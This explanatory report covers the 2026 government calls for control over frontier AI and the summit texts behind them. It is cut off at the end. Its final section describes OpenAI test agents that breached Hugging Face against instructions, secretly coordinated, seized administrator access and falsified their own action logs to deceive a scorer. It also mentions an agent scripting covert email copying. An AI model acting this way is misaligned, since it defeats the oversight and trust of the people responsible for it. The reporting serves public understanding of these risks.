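# Government calls for control over advanced AI, and the international gatherings behind them

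## What do governments mean by control over AI?

On 17 September 2026 King Charles III spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) to technology executives at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The guests included Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis, founder and chairman of the AI company Google DeepMind, and Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The King asked them, "Surely, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" LBC's *King Charles warns of 'existential dangers' of AI* prints much of the speech, and Mint's *AI safety fears* quotes the same sentence.

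The King is a constitutional head of state. Ministers who answer to Parliament make policy, and by convention he stays out of political disputes. According to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, a royal official had said before the meeting that he would not offer his own views. A listener could still infer a view from his question, but it committed no government department to anything. Elected leaders, who had more authority, soon used similar words. Four days later, 22 political leaders signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

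### The basic terms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, so a rule for frontier models needs a test for which models it covers. One such test is a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which an agreed action must follow.

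Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Both conditions must hold, so operators have not lost control of a program that misbehaves, even badly, if an engineer can switch it off. The leaders who signed the September Call pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) connects that passage of the Call with an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. Such an attack shows AI acting outside human direction, but does not by itself show that nobody could have stopped it.

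Officials describe this danger in different ways. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "runaway artificial intelligence" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned of AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". A member of the House of Lords later quoted his warning in a speech carried by Westminster Brief.

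Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If each new model does a larger share of that work, and does it better, progress speeds up while the people who used to check each step have less and less to do. Eventually, developers would be supervising work they no longer fully understand. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier AI models, wrote to Burnham that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI capabilities would outrun human oversight.

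Recursive self-improvement and loss of control are different, although officials often mention them together. A model could escape its operators' control without having built another model, and a company could automate most of its research and still be able to halt it. The two are related because fast, automated development leaves less time and fewer people to notice a fault.

### Four aims under one word

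Officials who speak of control over AI may have any of four aims in mind, and a measure that serves one aim can be useless for another.

The most literal meaning is human direction of a running system. A person sets the task, can see what the system is doing, and can correct it or switch it off. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Whoever operates the model holds this kind of control, and the tools for it are largely technical: monitoring, limits on which other systems an agent may reach, and a means of shutdown. Companies that joined the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), at a meeting convened from Paris in November, promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". That qualification matters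 because a developer can stop a model on its own servers, but if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its files, the developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else is running elsewhere.

A model that follows its user's every instruction can do great harm if the user is a criminal or terrorist. Keeping dangerous abilities from malicious users is therefore a separate aim from making AI obedient, and the two can conflict. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham says AI must be "kept out of the hands of bad actors". The Paris signatories were most concerned about misuse for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The usual safeguards are training a model to refuse certain requests, checking who gets access to its strongest abilities, and guarding its files against theft. None of these is secure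 once the files are public. The Paris signatories acknowledged the problem of "abliteration", a technique that strips a model of its trained refusals, and in the same sentence spoke of preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

Even if a company directs its model perfectly and keeps it out of criminals' hands, somebody still has to decide which risks the public should bear, and company directors do not answer to voters. Burnham meant public authority over the companies when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The tools for this kind of control are legal and institutional, and include standards, inspections, duties to report incidents, and penalties.

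Governments do not agree on which public authority this should be, and one that wants more public authority over AI may still want all of it to stay national. The Paris signatories wrote of "competent national authorities". Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, told Politico that he would personally prefer a new United Nations body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. InfoCom adds that he left the form open to avoid losing governments with reservations about the UN. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

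Governments often express worry about the pace of AI development but rarely ask for limits on it. The leaders behind the September Call repeated a warning from scientists and executives that "the pace of development could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", but the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, as InfoCom reports. The closest measure in their text is the idea of an international institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which would produce only a meeting. The Paris text comes somewhat closer, because its examples of a fail-safe mechanism include pauses, and it extends the mechanism to training and internal use. Even so, such a pause would temporarily stop one company's system and leave its competitors free to carry on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued more directly that companies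 and governments may need to coordinate efforts to slow the pace, as Mint notes. Governments probably hold back because they also want the growth they expect from AI; the Paris declaration opens with AI's economic, scientific and social promise.

### How one statement comes to mean several things

The King's speech moves between these aims within a few sentences. He spoke first of the systems themselves, saying that AI might develop "darker capacities", and then of their users, warning of such technologies "falling into the wrong hands". His question about sufficient means of control came directly after that warning, so on the narrowest reading he was asking for safeguards against misuse. But he went on to say that people wanted reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls", which safeguards against terrorists would not provide. Earlier he had called both the pace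 and the substance of AI intriguing and "deeply concerning".

Government texts also mix the aims, though in a more orderly way. One of the four guardrails Burnham proposed on 30 November is that AI should do what people want and that they can step in when it goes wrong. Two others cover openness towards governments and independent checks on developers, and the last includes the line about bad actors. He asked the heads of AI companies about the pace of progress, but no guardrail limits it. The Paris signatories put misuse and loss of control into a single sentence about evaluation. Translation makes "control" even less precise. The Finnish title of the September Call uses *hallinta*, which can mean management as well as mastery, while the Swedish title uses the plainer *kontroll*.

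A broad term like "control" can be useful because it lets governments worried about bioweapons and governments worried about autonomous agents sign the same statement. Some measures also address both concerns. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or the model acts unprompted, and pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before release, may reveal that ability in either case.

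Because "control" can mean any of four aims, it can be hard to tell whether a government has got the control it called for. A law that obliges every developer to install a shutdown mechanism, for example, would help keep AI under human direction. But it would do little about a fraudster whose model is working as he intends, it would give the public no say in what companies build, and it need not delay the next model. A minister could truthfully report progress on control despite little or no progress on the other three aims.

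### What kinds of text a gathering produces, and whom they bind

Leaders can also meet without agreeing to anything in writing. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reported that the September meeting at Dumfries House ended with no commitments. If leaders do produce a text, its force depends on who endorses it and whether they meant it to be legally binding.

A chair's summary is the host's own account of the discussion. The other participants need not have agreed to every sentence, and it binds nobody, including the host. It is useful as a record of which subjects came up. Governments also publish their own accounts, in which they tend to stress their own priorities. After the remote meeting in November, the British government's account� mentioned cancer and dementia treatments, while Takaichi mentioned technical exchanges on risk assessment.

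A declaration goes further, because governments endorse the wording itself. It states shared aims and normally creates no legal duty. The September Call is a declaration. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not a binding international regulation, sets up no UN agency, fixes no technical thresholds and creates no mandatory global testing regime. The Call does apply the word "mandatory" to "pre-deployment testing", but no company would have to comply until a legislature passed a law requiring it.

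A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. A company that breaks one risks damaging its reputation and perhaps facing stricter rules later. The promise can be more specific than a declaration because the company knows what it is able to do, but it also chooses the wording.

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. It binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, and it normally reaches companies only through the laws those states pass. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to bind themselves in law, not on its title or the rank of its signatories. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can all conclude treaties, but their signatures alone don't make a document one. None of the gatherings listed below produced a treaty.

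The November text fits more than one category. France published it as a call, in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government published it as a declaration, under the heading "Diplomatic statement". Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it, so it is a declaration for the governments and a voluntary commitment for the companies. Much of it uses the verb "commit", which sounds like a contract, but the French presidency gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, as Libnanews observes. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Where signatories promise to comply with standards set by national authorities, any legal force comes from those standards.

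The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are even less demanding. The Ditchley Foundation, which facilitated the talks, writes in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". It presents the principles as values and limits that people might use to judge their choices. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop them, as The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

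A text without legal force can still shape a later one. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows that Guterres took up the September Call's proposal for an international institution almost word for word. The Paris signatories cited the Call seven weeks after its launch, along with company commitments made at Seoul in 2024. The table lists the main international gatherings in chronological order, leaving out sessions of standing bodies, such as the G7 meeting on AI at Evian and the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026.

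| Date | Place | Convener | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | British government | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korean and British governments | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | French and Indian governments | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
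| February 2026 | New Delhi | Indian government | AI Impact Summit declaration |
| 17 September 2026 | Dumfries House, Scotland | King Charles III | None on the day |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Headquarters, New York | President of Finland and prime minister of Norway | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| 9 November 2026 | Remote meeting, convened from Paris | President of France | Paris Call (or Declaration) on AI safety and security |
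| 4 December 2026 | Buckingham Palace, London | King Charles III | Dumfries House Principles on AI |

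## How did official statements treat control before mid-2026?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, four international summits on AI produced five government texts. Only the first contains the word "control", which leaders took up again when they signed the Call for Control in September 2026. Ministers at the second summit described the danger of losing control more precisely, but wrote of models that evade "human oversight". The texts of the third and fourth summits do not mention this danger.

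| Text | Closest wording to control or its loss | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the European Union (EU) | None among those attending |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | None | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland |
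| Paris statement, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | 64 signatories | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | 87 countries and two organisations in one published list; 91 endorsers in later counts | No leading AI power |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government chose the subject of the Bletchley Park summit, and its agenda paper, *AI Safety Summit introduction*, singled out two risks from frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. Both appear in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which traces the substantial risks of frontier models to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend. "Issues of control" is a mild phrase that doesn't specify who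 might lose control of what, but the same paragraph warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both endorsed this wording, but they did not both endorse another summit text until New Delhi.

Governments committed to fairly little at Bletchley, and none promised a law or set a capability threshold. They agreed to keep cooperating, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a network of safety research, and develop risk-based policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

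Participants went further in their discussions. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a roundtable on loss of control, and her summary appears in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Her group considered existing AI systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal over time, and could do little in the real world. The group expected future models to overcome these weaknesses. Participants were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control, but they saw too little evidence to rule out that a future model might threaten humanity's survival. Possible responses included tighter restrictions on some frontier development and "potentially even a pause". At another roundtable, scientists called for off switches that nobody could remove.

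None of these measures, including a pause, appeared in the declaration that 28 governments endorsed in 2023. A minister reported a pause only as a topic of discussion. The British government published the summaries as the summit's chair and added that they were not British policy.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session of the Seoul summit six months later. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) mentions neither control nor oversight. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, and took note of safety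 commitments that companies made at the same summit. China refrained from signing but did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

Ministers met the next day and wrote a longer and much more exact text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were a model getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and copying and adapting itself without human approval. These behaviours are specific enough to test for, unlike "issues of control". Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to deceive its testers but hardly ever try, or it may try often and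 badly, so a government needs evidence on both to know how far it can rely on human oversight.

The ministers also recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage risk and in promoting credible external evaluations of models. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This wording is weak, but the Bletchley declaration contained nothing so specific. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists 27 countries and the EU as supporting the ministerial statement. China, Brazil and Ireland had been at Bletchley but are not on the list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new.

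### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed its February 2025 gathering the AI Action Summit. Safety is one of seven qualities listed in a priority that Reuters quotes from the resulting statement: "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement also praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but it does not discuss models that evade oversight or set any of the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to consider by then. Most of the commitments governments made in Paris concerned wider access to AI, AI projects in the public interest, and the technology's effects on jobs and energy use.

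HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists 64 signatories to the statement, including China, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The Americans gave no immediate explanation, Reuters reported, while a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little of practical use on global governance. According to *AI Summitry*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, both countries objected that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

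These objections conflict. The complaint about security fits Britain, which had put loss of control on the agenda at Bletchley, while the one about innovation fits the American vice president, JD Vance, who used the summit to attack Europe's "excessive regulation" and to warn against cooperating with China. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had ruled out any mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement refers to UN agreements and has "sustainable" in its title, so if the report is accurate, France refused two of the three demands. The statement doesn't mention existential risk, but that omission shouldn't be attributed to Washington alone, since France had planned a broad agenda long before the negotiations ended.

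The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi moved further from Bletchley. As CEPA points out, it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest passage to either subject is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not say whether "security" meant protecting people from an AI system, protecting the system from hackers, or something else. To address these aspects, they mentioned "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Elsewhere, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to computing resources, a collection of AI applications that other countries could copy, and a Trusted AI Commons, which gathers technical tools, benchmarks and good practice.

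The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration's preamble. The security paragraph in that draft is already in its final form, so any bargaining over it took place earlier. The wording was therefore not a last-minute concession, although Aletihad (2026) reported that the Indian government held back publication for a day to gain more signatories.

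The number of endorsers grew as the list stayed open. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations, while a copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91. The embassy's list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and every country at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye, either of which may have joined later. It also includes Finland and Norway, whose leaders launched the Call for Control seven months later, so endorsing the Delhi text did not mean a government was unconcerned about losing control of AI.

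The United States signed the Delhi text even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers at the think tank who attended the summit, suggests that the Trump administration may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing international rules and new institutions. The Delhi text made this easy, since it describes nearly every project it lists as "voluntary."

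### Did safety give way after Seoul?

Accounts of the summit series usually say that its focus moved from safety to growth. CEPA calls the Delhi summit the culmination of a gradual shift, and Brookings describes a move from "safety" in Britain and South Korea to "action" in Paris, and then to the spread of AI and economic development in India. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a paper on making national rules compatible, dates the change to the Paris summit, where it finds that innovation and adoption took precedence. As further signs of the change, it notes that in the same period Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the EU scaled back a planned directive on liability for harm from AI.

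The texts partly support this account. Nothing in the Paris or Delhi documents compares with the ministers' paragraph on evading oversight, and money was more prominent at both summits. According to CEPA, France announced €109 billion of investment in Paris, and the European Commission launched a plan called InvestAI. Fortune likewise described the week in Delhi as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

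But the wider agenda is older than the Paris summit. In December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley, the Global Partnership on AI held a ministerial meeting of 29 nations in New Delhi. *AI Safety* (2024), an essay critical of the enthusiasm for the term, compares that meeting's declaration with Bletchley's and finds it more favourable to innovation, with a hint that some compromises on safety might be necessary. The Bletchley Declaration itself referred to a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and to helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Safety was already one of three goals when leaders met in Seoul.

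The usual account also leaves out how uneven the change was. Concern about control had faded from the leaders' declarations by May 2024, but it peaked among ministers that same week. Officials with technical briefs were describing the problem more and more precisely while their heads of government were turning to other subjects.

After Seoul, work on safety continued in places where it did not need leaders' signatures. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted before the Paris summit that safety remained a core part of the summit's "Trust" track. In New Delhi, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, which covers AI agents and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Brookings describes sessions there on the difficulty of testing models whose abilities have outgrown existing benchmarks.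 But neither the report nor the sessions could commit governments to anything or give regulators new powers, and after Seoul the summit series no longer tied this work to a text that governments had endorsed.

The move from "safety" to "security" changed the subject as well as the label. Security suggests an adversary, such as a hacker or a terrorist, and it fits the second of the four aims of control, keeping dangerous abilities from malicious users. A government can work hard on AI security and still ignore a model that evades oversight on its own. The Bletchley Declaration had named both dangers, misuse and loss of control, in one sentence.

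### How hosts and guests shaped the wording

The summit series has no charter or permanent secretariat, so each host has largely decided what its summit is about. Britain chose to ask about loss of control, and a ministerial statement later published by the UK Parliament reported that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed the goals of safety, innovation and inclusiveness in his opening remarks, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024), and the leaders' declaration has the same three goals. India arranged its text under seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which is trustworthy AI.

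*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible international institutions, describes France's plans for its summit. The summit had five workstreams, on public goods, work, culture, trust and safety, and global governance. Its head, Anne Bouverot, wanted three initiatives: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Although the agenda was broad, the last proposal would have given public authorities more control over AI than anything Britain proposed at Bletchley. None of it appeared in the summit's statement.

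In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford policy memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) foresaw some of this before the Paris summit. They noted that the first hosts knew a good deal about advanced AI safety and that later hosts might know less. They also weighed three possible scopes for the series. A summit devoted only to the dangers of advanced AI can make concentrated progress, but many governments may find it too negative. Adding the benefits of advanced AI draws in more governments, as Seoul had shown. Adding general topics such as misinformation, as France did, raises the question of who should attend and risks dragging the series into disputes over issues such as social media regulation.

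The memo recommends splitting the summit into two tracks. In the first, countries with strong AI industries or expertise would discuss the governance of advanced AI with the leading companies. In the second, a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest, and the host would set the agenda. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate so that each host did not start afresh. This plan would have kept control on the agenda when the host changed, but it would also have limited that discussion to a small group that included AI companies and excluded most of the countries on the Delhi list. Two of the memo's thirty authors work at Google DeepMind, and others, including Bengio, were involved in the early summits, so the memo is not an outside assessment. Even so, its diagnosis has held up. In July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up also titled *The Future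 of the AI Summit Series*, still found host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, and argued that both limited the series' long-term effect on policy.

The guest list changed even faster than the agenda. Bletchley was a closed event for 28 countries, the EU and selected experts and companies. France invited about 90 countries, by GovAI's count, and India admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings. Although each additional government may object to a text, the larger group at the Seoul summit produced the stronger one. The leaders' declaration had eleven endorsers and does not address control, while the ministers' statement had 28 and is the strongest text of the series. Who drafts a document, and for what purpose, seems to matter at least as much as how many have to agree to it.

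No rule required hosts to reach unanimity. France published its statement without the United States, home to the most powerful AI companies, or the United Kingdom, although those two governments had done the most to promote AI safety institutes. India waited a day and won nearly everyone's support, including that of the United States, for wording that committed it to nothing. A host who wanted both American support and a clear statement about loss of control had little chance of getting them in 2025 or early 2026, because the American delegation openly dismissed such worries. In Paris, Vance had spoken of "hand-wringing about safety".

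### Critics and defenders of the wider agenda

Anda Bologa makes the most direct criticism in her commentary for CEPA, arguing that the Delhi declaration's "commons" and playbooks create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability while companies are deploying AI very quickly. RUSI judges the summit series by its original aims, which were to strengthen the science of frontier risk, have companies present and improve their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on cross-border dangers. By those standards, the Paris statement was a step back.

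Part of this criticism would also apply to Bletchley, where governments created no duties on testing, disclosure or liability. But at Bletchley governments said publicly that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, by intent or by accident, so anyone could later ask what they were doing about it. The Delhi declaration contains no such warning and gives people no similar basis for asking. If Velasco and Martinet's group are right, the early summits also had effects beyond their legal force, because they gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence and the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could build on them.

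Defenders of the wider agenda begin by asking who took part in the summits. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported that the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen called at Bletchley for more voices from the Global South and noted research suggesting that generative AI would widen global divides. Brookings says the agenda later shifted because much of the world wanted to share in AI and feared that regulation, cost, or systems built for other people's languages would shut it out. A government whose citizens can barely use AI has reason to resent a summit that deals only with restraining it.

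A second argument is about which dangers deserve attention. An article on the trade platform eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success because it shifted the focus from the risks discussed at Bletchley to innovation and the public good. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter report on Delhi, similarly contrasted "theoretical hazards" with spreading AI's benefits. Serious concern for present harms goes back to Bletchley, where a roundtable under Marietje Schaake of Stanford University concluded that known frontier models already threatened democracy and human rights. The word "theoretical" became harder to defend after AI agents attacked Hugging Face later in 2026.

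The case for access is strong, but access did not have to replace the warning about control. The two are compatible, since a country with computing power and trained engineers is better able to check the models its public services rely on. The Seoul ministers had put both in one document, with paragraphs on sharing AI's benefits fairly a page or two after their paragraph on models that evade oversight. Velasco and Schuler call for much the same combination in their follow-up, where they urge that wider public engagement not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

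### Human control over weapons

Governments discussed military AI in separate talks, where they still used the word "control". US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Here "control" literally means human direction, and it covers a single decision. That narrow scope probably made agreement possible, since neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The two leaders set up no means of verification and did not say how far AI may supply the warnings and assessments on which a president would act. A human could therefore make the decision, as agreed, because of a false alarm from an AI system.

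A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023, before Bletchley. The United States and China both supported the first summit's general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which stresses human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026, governments considered principles on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. About two weeks later, both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi.

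## Why did the warnings grow sharper in autumn 2026?

Until July 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI relied mostly on laboratory experiments and forecasts. That month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being told to, and by the end of August two long accounts of how it happened were public. When the leaders behind the September Call for Control referred to recent incidents, this was the best documented one they could have meant.

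### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than it gives customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

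Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began to work together.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

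The agents had already worked out the hidden answers when they broke into another company's systems. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and the three researchers conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as a search for solutions, but it confirms that its scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

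Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts that the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that on 16 July Hugging Face announced it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Its staff traced the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing OpenAI's later talk at a security conference, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been.

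OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents caused an outage. The managers who handled it did not know about the message board, and testing resumed once staff had fixed the faults they found. For almost eight weeks, OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents, but no one who could have ordered a halt seems to have understood what they were doing.

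The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. But on 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. That is why the computer scientist Stuart Russell could say in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" (Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*).

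### Faulty tests and deliberate evasion

People could read the incident as poor security or as evidence that AI systems will evade control, and the records support some of each.

OpenAI concedes much of the first reading, and a better-run laboratory might have avoided the incident. OpenAI did not run its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests, and now says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later repeated the test using the instructions and software that accompany its public product, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

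The agents' instructions told them to use one specified flaw and no other, so poor security does not explain why they kept going. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, mostly because they expected it to help other agents. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A few agents refused to take part, so the others could have refused too. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, apparently as trials. In the cases the investigators saw, agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not a human. That is somewhat reassuring, but a human supervisor who relied on the same records would also have been misled.

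The outside investigators described the limits of their work at length. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the dates, agreed the seven questions and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not question the main model involved. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future investigations to cover such questions and to trace root causes, The Decoder reports. The investigators' figures are therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how likely other agents are to do it.

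80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts disclosures from two labs besides OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's staff had misconfigured those tests, so the case is weaker evidence of evasion than OpenAI's, though the mistake made the outside organisations no safer. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. In one that it published in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

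OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) states that thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German programming site and that the EU is investigating. This database entry was generated automatically, and its details need confirmation from a better source before anyone relies on them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control into three degrees, called deviation, bounded and strict, according to severity and persistence. This is more informative than counting incidents, because the cases vary so much. The July intrusion did little economic harm and ended within weeks, so it belongs well below the strict degree. It was new because of the number of agents working together. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, and a safety test that examines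 one agent at a time could miss that.

### Warnings from inside the industry

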